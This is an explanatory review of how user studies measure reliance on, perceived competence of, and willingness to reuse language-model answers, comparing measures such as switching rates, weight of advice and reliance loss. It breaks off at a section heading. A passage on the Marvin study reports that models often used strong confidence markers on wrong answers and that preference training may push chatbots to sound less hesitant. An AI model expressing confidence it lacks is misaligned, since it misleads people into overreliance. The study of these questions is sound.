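# Reliance, perceived competence and willingness to work again in user studies of language-model answers

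## What reliance, perceived competence and willingness to work again mean

Researchers who study how people use answers from a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually record one or more of three things: whether people act on an answer (reliance), how competent they judge the system to be, and whether they would choose to work with it again. These measures can give conflicting results. In *REL-A.I.*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had people play trivia with two artificial agents. One agent's phrasing ranged from certain to fairly sure, and the other's from fairly sure to doubtful. People rated the more hesitant agent less competent, and fewer of them wanted another round with it. But when both agents opened an answer with the same moderately confident phrase, such as "I'm pretty sure it's...", people accepted the hesitant agent's answer more often.

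Reliance is the behaviour of treating a system's answer as good enough to use, and acting on it instead of using one's own judgement or looking the answer up. Perceived competence is a person's rating of how able the system is, whatever its actual accuracy. Willingness to work again is whether a person would rather have the system than the alternative, or outside option, which might be working alone, looking things up or using another system.

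In ordinary life, reliance, perceived competence and willingness to work again often don't go together. A driver may think her old satnav is poor, follow it anyway through a town she doesn't know, and switch to her phone once it has charged. A keen crossword solver may think a chatbot is very good at crosswords and still want to do the next one without it.

### Trust and reliance

Lee and See (2004) defined trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, although trusting a machine and relying on it mean much the same in everyday speech. Their paper, *Trust in automation*, reviews research on how people work with autopilots, industrial controllers and similar machinery. It defines trust as the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose.

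They place trust and reliance on a chain from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs about a machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. Trust comes near the start of this chain and reliance at the end, so other factors can stop someone who trusts a machine from relying on it. An operator may trust an automatic controller and mean to use it but have no time to switch it on, or switching it on may take more effort than it saves. Confidence in one's own skill matters too. A bookkeeper can trust a chatbot's arithmetic completely and still add up the column herself because she is quicker.

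People rely on a system they don't trust when the alternatives are worse. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a paper on how researchers measure trust and reliance, notes that a person may have to rely on a system that they do not trust highly. The driver with the old satnav is in that position. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more but relied more on AI, so they may have been in that position too.

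Experiments suggest that trust predicts behaviour, but only weakly. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), people made a decision before and after talking to a conversational AI. Of the kinds of trust tested, only trust in the system's competence predicted the second decision, with a standardised coefficient of 0.21 that was only just statistically significant. The person's stance before the conversation was a stronger predictor, with a coefficient of 0.48.

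Changing people's trust in a model does not necessarily help them decide when to rely on it. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, randomly assigned 500 people to see either a standard disclaimer or fuller warnings about the risks of using language models for health information. The fuller warnings lowered trust by a little under half a standard deviation but did not make people more confident about when to rely on a model. Participants reported both outcomes themselves, so the experiment does not show what they would have done with an actual answer.

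Studies use the word "trust" differently. Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026), in *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, define it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. To measure it, they gave each participant ten tokens, worth a penny each, and let them choose how many to send to a partner, who got triple the amount and could return some or none of it. Lee and See would call that choice a behaviour. Zhou and colleagues, in the trivia study, treat trust as a special case of reliance. The word in a paper's title is therefore a poor guide to what the study measured, and it is safer to check whether participants reported a feeling or made a choice.

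### Overreliance and appropriate reliance

Overreliance means accepting the system's answer when it is wrong. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, give the example of *Mata v. Avianca*, a US federal case in which the court sanctioned attorneys who had submitted rulings that an AI system had made up.

Appropriate reliance means accepting an answer when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Suppose a chatbot gives Tallinn as the capital of Estonia and Sydney as the capital of Australia. Someone who accepts Tallinn and rejects Sydney relies appropriately. Someone who accepts both overrelies on the chatbot for Australia, and someone who rejects both rejects a correct answer for Estonia.

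The example also shows why you can't distinguish good use from bad by the reliance rate alone, which is the share of decisions in which a person took the system's answer. A person who rejected Tallinn and accepted Sydney got both decisions wrong, but has the same 50% reliance rate as the person who got both right.

People relied too much or too little on automation long before chatbots. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not step in. They also describe paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. A designer who tried only to raise reliance, or only to lower it, would have made one of these problems worse.

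Appropriate reliance is harder to score than to define. If a person already knew that Tallinn was the capital of Estonia, accepting a chatbot's answer may show only agreement. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* notes that acceptance alone does not show whether the person relied on the system or already had the same answer in mind. For health questions, Zhou, Tu and colleagues observe that people often cannot check what a model tells them, so their real decision may be whether to ask a model at all.

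### Warmth and competence

The idea of asking people how competent an artificial agent is comes from social psychology. Fiske, Cuddy and Glick (2007) argue in *Universal dimensions of social cognition* that people judge one another mainly on warmth, which is perceived intent (including friendliness, sincerity and helpfulness), and competence, which is perceived ability (including skill and intelligence). They explain this in evolutionary terms, since someone who meets a stranger needs to know whether the stranger means well, and then whether the stranger can act on those intentions. People tend to judge warmth first and give it more weight.

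*A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content* (Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues, 2002) proposed that people rate many social groups high on one of these two judgements and low on the other. In the surveys that the later review covers, people tended to see old people as kind but less able and rich people as able but cold.

In research begun in the 1990s under the name "Computers Are Social Actors", Nass and colleagues found that people apply social rules to computers. In one experiment, people who evaluated a computer's performance on that same computer gave kinder answers than people who used another computer or paper. Competence ratings may therefore partly reflect politeness.

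In *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2023) then tested the two dimensions on AI systems in nine studies with 3,300 participants. In one study, 99 people wrote down their impressions of systems such as Siri, the Go-playing program AlphaGo and Netflix's film recommender. About 9% of what they wrote concerned warmth and about 11% concerned competence, and the traits that make up these dimensions took up more of the text than other common themes. *The silicon service spectrum* (2024) reports that people perceive chatbots mainly along the same two dimensions.

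Competence ratings can rise for reasons other than accuracy. McKee and colleagues found that people saw systems as more competent when they operated independently of human direction, but a system can run without supervision and still be wrong. In the trivia study, participants gave higher competence ratings to one of two otherwise identical agents when it occasionally added a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!"

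Perceived competence is also only part of why people choose to work with a partner again. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, had people play Coins, a game in which two players collect coloured coins and a player loses points when the other takes a coin of their colour. The agents were either selfish or considerate, and some had half their moves scrambled. People rated the agents without scrambled moves more competent overall, but when choosing between the two selfish agents, they preferred the one with scrambled moves. This makes sense, because a selfish agent that plays badly collects fewer coins and so does less damage to its partner.

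### Epistemic markers and within-subject designs

A language model's answer often includes an epistemic marker, a phrase that states how sure the speaker is and so signals how much weight to give the answer. Zhou and colleagues call strong markers ("I'm certain it's...") strengtheners, moderate ones ("I believe it's...") weakened strengtheners, and weak ones ("it could be...") weakeners. They took their examples from the phrases that nine publicly available models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, produced most often. They left out plain answers of the form "The answer is..." because people rarely override them, so these answers reveal little about how people weigh confidence.

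Moderate markers such as "likely" leave the most room for interpretation. One person may take "likely" to mean nine chances in ten and another six in ten. Earlier research that Zhou and colleagues draw on found that people differ a good deal in how they interpret such phrases, though each person is fairly consistent.

A within-subject design accounts for differences in how readily people rely on an agent, because each person meets every condition and the researcher compares that person with themselves. Suppose Ana accepts 70% of one agent's moderately confident statements and 75% of another's, while Ben, who is warier, accepts 30% and 35%. Both rely on the second agent five percentage points more. If Ana had met only the first agent and Ben only the second, the researcher would have seen reliance fall from 70% to 35% and wrongly concluded that people rely less on the second agent.

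The usual alternative is a between-subject design, in which each person sees one condition and random assignment balances people like Ana and people like Ben across conditions. It works but tends to need more people. McKee and colleagues used both designs with the Coins game. Two studies had around 100 participants each, and everyone played with all four agents. Another had 301 participants, who each played with one agent and then chose whether to play a second round with it or alone.

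In a within-subject design, someone who has just met a confident agent may judge a hesitant one more harshly than if they had seen it on its own, so the competence rating becomes partly a comparison. Zhou and colleagues wanted this contrast because it encourages people to form a separate impression of each agent. But someone who uses a single chatbot at home has no second agent to compare it with, so it is unclear how far the ratings apply to them.

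### Why the choice of measure matters

A company that runs a chatbot can easily collect ratings and count return visits, but neither measures whether people acted on wrong answers. A user who gets a fluent but mistaken explanation of a tax rule may give it five stars, come back the next day, and discover the mistake months later or never.

The trivia result makes the problem more specific. Suppose a developer rewrites a chatbot's answers so that they sound more hesitant, and then sees its ratings and return visits fall. The developer might conclude that people have become more careful with everything the chatbot tells them. Over all the statements in the trivia game, people did take fewer answers from the hesitant agent. But they took more of its moderately confident ones, and if some of those had been wrong, the extra acceptances would have been extra mistakes. (The game itself hid the answers,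 so nobody could reject one for being visibly false.)

Zhou and colleagues criticize the practice of testing only the model. Developers often check whether a model is verbally calibrated, meaning that the confidence it expresses matches its chance of being right. Zhou and colleagues argue that two models that pass this test perfectly could use the same phrase and still lead people to different decisions, because people interpret the phrase in light of how the model usually talks.

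Records of real conversations are better evidence of behaviour than ratings are, but they are still incomplete. Biswas and Lin sorted users' replies in hundreds of thousands of exchanges with chatbots, and counted a user as accepting an answer if the user moved on without questioning it. Such transcripts do not show what the user privately believed or did next, or establish whether the answer was correct. A user who moves on can leave the same record whether the answer was true or false. To detect overreliance, a researcher has to know both what the person did and whether the answer was right.

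## How each of the three is measured

The trivia study measured reliance without scoring anyone's answers. Participants saw an agent's statement and chose either to rely on it or to look the answer up, and the researchers counted the choices:

rely-or-look-up rate = answers the person relied on ÷ answers the person saw

Researchers can calculate this rate over everything an agent said (pooled reliance) or over one class of statement that two agents both make, such as "I'm pretty sure it's..." (matched reliance). The rate is useful when people have no initial answer of their own, but it depends heavily on how easy it is to look things up. If a search takes two minutes instead of five seconds, more people will rely on the agent, even if they think no better of it. Since nobody checks the answers, the rate can't show whether relying on the agent was a mistake.

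### Asking for the person's own answer first

Most experiments on AI advice use questions with right answers and ask people for their own answers before showing them the advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 people two hard reasoning questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT) and two photographs of jars of beans to count. Each person answered without help, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, and answered again, with a small bonus for being right at either stage. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviews 22 experiments, 20 of which used a procedure like this one, with two or more steps.

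With both answers in hand, researchers can calculate two rates, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls the agreement fraction and the switch fraction:

agreement = final answers that match the system's ÷ all answers

switching after disagreement = answers changed to match the system's ÷ answers on which the person and the system first disagreed

Agreement includes cases where the person already had the model's answer in mind. Switching excludes these by counting only the questions where the person's initial answer differed from the model's.

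Bo and colleagues asked people to answer first because they worried that paid online participants who saw the question and the advice together would not bother to think, which would make overreliance look more common than it is. But people often ask a chatbot because they have not worked out an answer. Results from two-step experiments therefore apply better to people who have already tried the question, such as a student checking her homework, than to people who ask straight away.

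### Schemmer and colleagues' two ratios

A switch may be wise or foolish, so Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, split the disagreements by who was right at first. They proposed two ratios:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers that the person corrected after right advice ÷ all cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right

relative self-reliance = right first answers that the person kept despite wrong advice ÷ all cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong

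In plainer words, these are the share corrected and the share kept. A person who relies perfectly scores 1 on both.

Schemmer and colleagues excluded every case in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, because agreement does not necessarily mean reliance. They also thought it mattered morally who caused an error. For example, a doctor who misses a cancer only because of an AI's wrong advice is in a different moral position from one who would have missed it anyway.

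The ratios are harder to define when a question has more than two options, because the person and the AI can disagree and both be wrong. Bo and colleagues counted switching from one wrong LSAT option to another as overreliance, and keeping the original wrong option as correct self-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues count someone as correctly self-reliant only if their first answer was right. "Relative self-reliance" may therefore refer to different quantities in different papers.

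### Twenty questions

Suppose Clara answers 20 yes/no questions, sees a chatbot's answer to each, and answers again.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clara right at first | 6 (kept all 6) | 4 (kept 1, gave up 3) |
| Clara wrong at first | 8 (corrected 6, left 2) | 2 (left both) |

Clara got 10 of the 20 questions right on her own (50%), and the chatbot got 14 right (70%). They disagreed on 12 questions, and she switched to the chatbot's answer on nine of them. On eight of the 12, she was wrong and the chatbot was right. She switched on six of those eight, so her relative AI reliance is 0.75. On the other four, she was right and the chatbot was wrong. She kept her answer on one of those four, so her relative self-reliance is 0.25. Her final score was 13 (65%), made up of the six questions she and the chatbot both got right, the six answers she corrected and the one right answer she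 kept.

Three other people start with the same answers as Clara and see the same advice. Dev always takes the chatbot's answer and Eva never does. Finn switches as often as Clara, but he corrects all eight of his wrong answers and gives up only one right one.

| Measure | Clara | Dev | Eva | Finn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 85% | 100% | 40% | 85% |
| Switching after disagreement | 75% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
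| Share corrected | 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Share kept | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy after disagreement | 58% | 67% | 33% | 92% |
| Final accuracy | 65% | 70% | 50% | 85% |

Agreement and switching are the same for Clara and Finn, although Finn got four more questions right than Clara. Eva ignored the chatbot and still agreed with it on 40% of the questions. The share corrected makes Dev look as good as Finn, and the share kept makes Eva look best, so neither ratio means much without the other.

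Ranking users by final accuracy gives the right order but doesn't show the reason for it. Clara beat her unaided score, which a developer might report as a success, but she would have done even better by accepting every chatbot answer, as Dev did. Accuracy after disagreement (7 of Clara's 12) excludes the questions on which she and the chatbot initially agreed, but it doesn't separate the answers she corrected from those she kept.

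Bo and colleagues add a ratio that picks out Clara's real problem. They divide the rate at which people take helpful advice by the rate at which they take harmful advice:

appropriate reliance ratio = share corrected ÷ (1 − share kept)

Clara's ratio is 0.75 ÷ 0.75 = 1. She followed the chatbot three times in four both when it was right and when it was wrong, so her switching shows no sign that she could tell the difference. Finn's ratio is 4. Dev's is 1, like Clara's, so the ratio can't distinguish someone who accepts everything from someone who accepts most things indiscriminately.

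Clara's share kept is based on only four questions, so keeping one more right answer would have doubled it to 0.5. There are fewer such questions when the AI is more accurate, because it gives wrong advice less often. For this reason, researchers often choose or invent wrong advice, and Bo and colleagues calculated their ratios across everyone in a condition instead of person by person.

Even "overreliance" has several values here, so anyone comparing it across papers has to check the denominator first. Clara gave up a right answer for a wrong one three times. That is 75% of the cases where she was right and the chatbot wrong, but only 25% of all 12 disagreements, the denominator used in the appendix of *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. An older approach, also described in the review, looks only at final answers and so includes the two questions that Clara and the chatbot both got wrong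 from the start. By that count, she ended up with the chatbot's wrong answer on five of the six questions it got wrong, or 83%.

A single combined score can hide differences in real experiments too. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw example-based explanations corrected more of their wrong answers than people who saw feature-based ones, but kept fewer of their right answers than people who saw no explanation. An average of the share of wrong answers corrected and the share of right answers kept could have shown almost no change.

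A single score for appropriate reliance can also rise when people are no better at spotting the AI's errors, because following the AI more often raises the score whenever the AI is right more often than wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured appropriate reliance as an overall percentage and found that adding written explanations raised it by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. However, the explanations' effect on how often people followed right advice was not measurably different from their effect on how often people followed wrong advice.

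### Relying too much, or on the wrong answers

Clara's results conflict on whether she relied on the chatbot too much or too little. Her final score was below the chatbot's, which suggests too little. But her final answer was wrong in five of the disagreements, three times because she accepted bad advice, which suggests too much. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out the same contradiction in published experiments. They argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance mixes up how often a person follows the AI with how well the person chooses when to follow it.

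They define a person's reliance level as the probability of taking the AI's answer when the two disagree, which for Clara is 9 in 12. They then compare the person's score with three others:

- The baseline is the better of the two scores from always using one's own answer and always using the AI's. For Clara this is the chatbot's 14.
- The benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the question and both answers and makes the best possible use of them. If the questions contain enough clues to tell who is right every time, this is 18, since Clara and the chatbot were both wrong on two.
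- The constrained benchmark is the best score that the ideal decision-maker could get while following the AI exactly as often as the person did. Following it on nine disagreements means taking all eight pieces of good advice and one bad one, for a score of 17.

The distance from baseline to benchmark, four questions here, is the most that anyone could gain by choosing well between the two answers. Guo and colleagues use it as the unit for two kinds of loss:

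reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) ÷ (benchmark − baseline) = (18 − 17) ÷ 4 = 0.25

discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline) = (17 − 13) ÷ 4 = 1

Clara lost one question because she followed the chatbot slightly too often and four because she followed it on the wrong questions. A warning that only made her more reluctant to follow it would at best prevent the one-question loss, so she needs help telling which answers to doubt.

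This calculation assumes that the questions and answers contained clues Clara could have used to tell who was right. If they contained none, the ideal decision-maker would follow the chatbot on all 12 disagreements, because it was right on eight of them, and would score 14. By that standard, Clara relied on the chatbot too little. Her score of 13 also equals the expected score from following the chatbot on nine disagreements chosen at random. Schemmer and colleagues make the related point that when nobody can detect an AI's errors, the best policy is to follow either the person or the AI, whichever is more accurate on average.

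Whether a person relied too much on an answer depends on what they could have known, which researchers have to estimate in a real experiment. This is hard when every question is a different piece of text. Guo and colleagues calculate a generous benchmark, which treats each question as if its content revealed who was right, and a cautious one, which groups similar questions together. They used the generous benchmark for their main results and checked their conclusions against the cautious one.

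Guo and colleagues then reanalyzed three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered LSAT questions with AI advice, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had led people to rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis found that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but that this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all the lost performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions. In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI. The AI was so much better at the task that people's own answers added almost nothing. The benchmark was barely above the baseline, so the experiment could hardly have shown people and AI doing better together than the AI alone.

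The framework scores payoffs, so an error counts for more when it reduces the payoff more. If the two answers were equally likely to be right, the measured loss would be very small whichever one a person chose.

### Numbers and longer pieces of work

Yes/no measures fit badly when the answer is a number, because people often move part of the way towards the advice. Researchers then use weight of advice:

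weight of advice = (final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial)

If someone guesses that a jar holds 500 beans, sees a suggestion of 800 and settles on 650, the weight is 150 ÷ 300 = 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it gives 1. Someone who moves away from the advice gets a negative weight, and someone who overshoots it gets more than 1. (The appendix of *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* prints this fraction upside down.)

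The formula can give extreme weights when the advice is close to the first guess, because the denominator is then tiny. One participant in the study by Bo and colleagues guessed 600, saw a suggestion of 544 and answered 4,480, which gives a weight of −69.3. The researchers discarded weights above 5 or below −5. An average weight can also mislead, since 0.5 may mean that everyone moved halfway toward the advice or that half the people adopted it and half ignored it. Weights in the bean task tended to cluster at two values.

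The measured rate of reliance depends on the cut-off a researcher chooses. In the same set of trials, Bo and colleagues found that people relied on the advice 79.7% of the time if any movement towards it counted, 60.7% if they had to move more than halfway, and 32.7% if they had to adopt it almost completely. A high weight on the advice doesn't necessarily mean overreliance, because advice that is far too low can still improve a guess that was even lower. The researchers therefore scored each piece of advice against the person's own first estimate.

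Essays and travel plans have no single right answer to compare against. For *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) therefore planted plausible false statements in a chatbot's answers. They had 77 people use the chatbot to solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip, then looked at how far the false statements had affected the finished work. The researchers knew exactly what was false, which is rare outside a laboratory. But an error may be missing from a summary only because the person left that passage out. Liu and colleagues also note that the finished work doesn't show whether someone weighed the chatbot's answer or pasted it in unread, so they recorded clicks, scrolling, copying and pasting as well.

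### Ratings of competence

The quickest way to measure perceived competence is one question, such as "How competent was this agent?", with answers from 1 to 5. If researchers ask it at the end and average the answers over enough people, they can see which of two agents left the better impression. The question takes seconds to answer, so they can ask it about every agent in an experiment without tiring participants.

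A single rating covers everything the agent said, so two people who both tick 3 on a five-point scale may mean different things. Perhaps one noticed a wrong answer and the other disliked the tone. The researcher can't connect the rating to any particular answer, or tell how much of it reflects an opinion the person held before meeting the agent. The scale is also coarse, so someone who thinks slightly less of an agent after a hesitant answer may still tick 4.

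Asking several related questions deals with some of this. The Partner Modelling Questionnaire measures how capable people think a machine is as a partner in conversation. *Talking to...uh...um...Machines* (Jacka, Peña and colleagues, 2025) used its three subscales: competence and dependability (nine items), human-likeness (six) and communicative flexibility (three). With several items, researchers can check whether people answer them consistently, which they can't do with a single item. Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that approaches 1 when people answer a set of items in the same way, was 0.91 for the competence and dependability items before the task and 0.93 after it. For the flexibility items, it was only 0.53 before the task.

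Giving the questionnaire both before and after the task proved at least as useful as adding the extra items. In the experiment, people took turns with a computer voice naming objects on a grid. The voice was fluent for some people and began with "uh" or "um" for others. The two groups gave similar competence and dependability scores beforehand. Afterwards, the hesitant voice scored higher than the fluent one because the fluent voice's score had dropped, while the hesitant voice's had hardly moved. With only the final ratings, researchers could have concluded that hesitation made the voice seem more competent. A better explanation is that something about playing with the fluent voice disappointed people, and that hesitation reduced the disappointment.

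This result looks like the reverse of the trivia study's, in which people rated the hesitant agent less competent. The two are hard to compare, because an "um" before the name of an object is weak evidence of whether the name is right, and because the questionnaire is about conversational ability. Someone could reasonably think a chatbot is an excellent conversational partner but a poor source of facts.

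Trust scales are even broader. The Human-Computer Trust scale measures how understandable, technically competent and reliable a system seems, how attached the person feels to it, and how much faith they have in it. Only the technical competence items measure what this report calls perceived competence. Strong attachment can offset a low opinion of the system's ability in the total score.

Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, gave this scale to 19 people after showing them either one or ten answers from a language model to the same question. They found no statistically significant differences, but with only 19 people this is weak evidence either way. One participant said in an interview that frequent disagreement among the ten answers would lower their trust, but also that ten varied answers made the model seem knowledgeable.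 Someone who feels both might lower their reliability rating and raise their competence rating, leaving the total unchanged.

Some trust questionnaires also include items about the person answering. *Knowing About Knowing* used two parts of the Trust in Automation questionnaire, one on trust in the system and one on the person's general propensity to trust. The propensity items help explain why two people treat the same chatbot differently, but they don't measure its perceived competence.

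These questionnaires cannot replace a record of what people did. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared people's self-reported reliance on an AI system with how often they followed its advice. The correlation was 0.425, so the questionnaire accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. People who used the underlying evidence more reported relying on the system less, as one would expect of people who check its advice.

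### Willingness to work again

People's answers to questions about working with a system again may depend on the alternative each question offers. Suppose Omar finds a chatbot more useful than working alone but less useful than a rival chatbot. Without changing his opinion, he would say yes if asked whether he would like another round with the first chatbot, but pick the rival if asked to choose between the two. He might answer 5 if asked to rate from 1 to 7 how likely he is to use the first chatbot again.

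A yes/no question about another round often doesn't specify the alternative, so people may take "no" to mean different things, such as working alone, looking things up or going home. If no further round follows, answering "yes" also commits them to nothing. Politeness may also raise the share of people who say yes, since people in Nass and colleagues' experiment evaluated a computer more kindly when they were still sitting at it.

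In a forced choice between two agents, turning down one means taking the other. This method detects small preferences well, but it can't show whether people want either agent, because someone who found both useless still has to choose. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) studies similar choices, in which people select among AI advisers that differ in how well their recommendations and their reasoning match the person's own. Much personal and moral advice has no agreed right answer, so researchers can't score such a choice as right or wrong and instead try to explain why people made it.

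An intention-to-use scale asks how far people agree with a statement such as "I would use this system again". It records strength of feeling, which a yes/no question can't, but a high rating doesn't commit anyone to using the system again. Unless the statement names an alternative, people compare the system with whatever they would normally do instead, which might be using a search engine or asking a knowledgeable sister.

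In a partner choice with consequences, participants get what they choose. In one of McKee and colleagues' studies with the Coins game, participants chose whether to play a second round with the same agent or alone. If the round also pays for performance, a researcher can estimate roughly how much money a participant's choice gives up. Suppose Clara faces another 20 questions at 10p for each right answer, and her accuracy stays the same. She can expect to earn £1.30 with the chatbot and £1 alone, so she gives up about 30p if she chooses to work alone. She may do it because she enjoys working things out, or because she wrongly believes that she does better by herself. Her choice doesn't show which reason applies, so it helps to ask her how well she thinks she did.

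Even when willingness to work again is measured by a choice with consequences, it differs from reliance because the person is deciding whether to use the chatbot again, not whether to accept a single answer already in front of them. Clara can accept nine of the chatbot's answers in one round and still turn it down for the next.

### The measures compared

| Measure | What it covers | When researchers take it | Outside option | Incentive |
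|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rely-or-look-up rate | One answer at a time | At each answer | Looking it up | Whatever the game awards, plus the effort of looking up |
| Agreement | One answer at a time | At the final answer | One's own judgement | Often a bonus for right answers |
| Switching after disagreement | One answer at a time | Before and after the advice | One's own first answer | Often a bonus for right answers |
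| Share corrected and share kept | One answer at a time, split by who was right | Before and after the advice | One's own first answer | Often a bonus for right answers |
| Weight of advice | One numerical estimate at a time | Before and after the advice | One's own first estimate | Often a bonus for close estimates |
| Reliance loss and discrimination loss | A set of answers | Worked out after the experiment | One's own first answer | The task's payoffs, which enter the calculation |
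| Planted errors that survive | A finished piece of work | At the end of the task | Checking, or writing it oneself | Varies |
| Single competence item | The whole system | Usually once, at the end | None | None |
| Partner Modelling Questionnaire | The whole system, as a partner in conversation | Before and after, or only after | None | None |
| Multi-item trust scale | The whole system, and sometimes the person | Usually after each condition | None | None |
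| Yes/no question about another round | The whole system | At the end | Often unstated | None, unless the round takes place |
| Forced choice between two agents | Two whole systems | After meeting both | The other agent | None, unless the choice takes effect |
| Intention-to-use scale | The whole system | At the end | Usually unstated | None |
| Partner choice with consequences | The whole system | Before the next round | Named, such as playing alone | The next round, and any pay that depends on it |

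## Trivia games in which the answer is hidden

The trivia study grew out of an earlier game by the same researchers. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) studied how people respond to expressions of confidence or uncertainty in a language model's answers. They first collected such expressions, called epistemic markers, by giving nine models 284 exam questions with 49 differently worded instructions, most of which asked for an expression of confidence. Without such a request, only about 5% of answers contained a marker. When the instructions asked for confidence, markers became common, and on average the models used strong ones more often than weak ones. But 47% of the answers with strong markers were wrong.

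### Marvin and the capital cities

Zhou and colleagues turned the most common phrases into opening lines for an imaginary AI agent, Marvin. They borrowed the format from an experiment in which people classified shapes with an AI's help. Players saw a question such as "What is the capital of Palau?" and the start of Marvin's reply, such as "I'm certain it's...", then chose either to rely on Marvin or to look the answer up later. The researchers picked the capitals that users of the quiz site Sporcle found hardest, so that most players would have little besides Marvin's phrasing to guide their choice.

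In the simplest version of the game, 25 people each responded to 106 questions without seeing Marvin's answers. They relied on Marvin 89% of the time after a strong marker and about 10% of the time after a weak one. They relied on it 86% of the time after a plain opening such as "The answer is...", so people may take an answer that doesn't mention confidence as a confident one.

Among the moderate markers, 44% of players relied on "I think it's...", 52% on "I'm pretty sure it's...", 64% on "I believe it's..." and 80% on "I'm pretty certain it's...". With 25 players, the 28-point gap between "pretty sure" and "pretty certain" is a difference of seven people.

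Three more groups of 25 played 50 rounds each. These players saw Marvin's whole answer and found out after each round how their choice had turned out. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking the answer up scored nothing. If a player thinks Marvin has a probability *p* of being right, the expected score from relying is:

*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

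Relying is therefore the better choice whenever *p* is above one half. A player whose estimate that Marvin is right drops from 95% to 85% will still rely on it, but a drop from 52% to 48% will make the player look the answer up instead. Moderate markers often leave people near one half, so they are useful for detecting small changes in what people think of an agent.

For one of the three groups, Marvin used strong markers only with right answers and weak markers only with wrong ones. These players made the better choice 97% of the time. For another group, Marvin gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. These players overrelied on it, accepting 73% of its confident wrong answers. Marvin's markers were accurate for the remaining 30 rounds, but the players made the better choice only 86% of the time. The last group instead saw five hesitant right answers early on, and its rate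 of better choices later recovered to 98%.

All of these figures probably overstate how well the average player did, because Zhou and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring fifth of players to exclude people who were not taking the task seriously. Some of the removed players may have been trying hard but relying on wrong answers.

The confident mistakes also seemed to change how players understood Marvin's weak markers, which it used correctly throughout. Zhou and colleagues report that players relied on weak markers 9% of the time after the confident mistakes, compared with 3% in the group that never saw an answer. Elsewhere, the paper gives the second figure as 9.5%, which would mean there was no increase. The evidence was thin, but it suggested that people interpret one phrase in light of the others a speaker uses. The researchers tested that idea directly in Rel-A.I.

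*Relying on the Unreliable* also includes some evidence about which replies people prefer. Developers train chatbots partly on data in which human judges choose between two replies. In the datasets that Zhou and colleagues examined, weak markers appeared in 5.02% of rejected replies and 4.47% of chosen ones. A reward model, a program that predicts such choices, gave openings with weak markers an average score of −1.86, compared with 0.82 for strong markers and 4.03 for plain statements. The judges did not have to act on any answer, so their choices are closer to ratings than to reliance. However, the choices suggest that training a chatbot on people's preferences may make it sound less hesitant, even if the developer does not intend this.

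### How the Rel-A.I. game works

Zhou and colleagues posted a preprint of Rel-A.I. in July 2024, revised it in October 2024, and published the paper in April 2025. The versions differ most on greetings, so it matters which version a number comes from.

A round has the same choice and scoring as a round with Marvin. Players know that their points don't affect their pay of about $15 an hour.

The main change is that each person plays with several agents, in random order, and every answer stops after its epistemic marker. Hiding the rest of the answer prevents players from judging it by what they already know. Someone who half remembers that Estonia's capital begins with T would feel much surer on seeing "Tallinn", whatever phrase came before it. Outside the laboratory, people see the whole answer and often accept or doubt it because of its content, so the game measures how much weight they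 give to a phrase when they have almost nothing else to judge by.

Looking up the answer is also unusually easy in this game, because players lose no points and only have to say that they will do it. The game may therefore make people seem more careful than they would be at home, although this should affect all the agents about equally.

Players also rate each agent's warmth, competence and humanlikeness on five-point scales. The humanlikeness scale runs from sounding automatically generated to sounding like the player or a friend. Because players never see an answer, they have little besides the agent's phrasing to judge its competence by.

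The researchers then measure willingness to work again by asking players whether, if there were another round of questions, they would rather answer alone or with the agent. The question specifies an alternative to the agent, but no further round follows, and it is unclear what answering "alone" would involve. During the game, the alternative to the agent was looking things up, and the questions were hard enough that few players could have managed without doing so. A player who imagined working alone with a search engine had a much better alternative in mind than one who imagined guessing.

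The phrases came from the same collection as Marvin's, which the researchers gathered from models between June and November 2023. Newer models may express doubt differently, and people who have used chatbots for longer may interpret the same words differently. All the players were in the United States, and the questions were in English.

### A confident agent and a hesitant one

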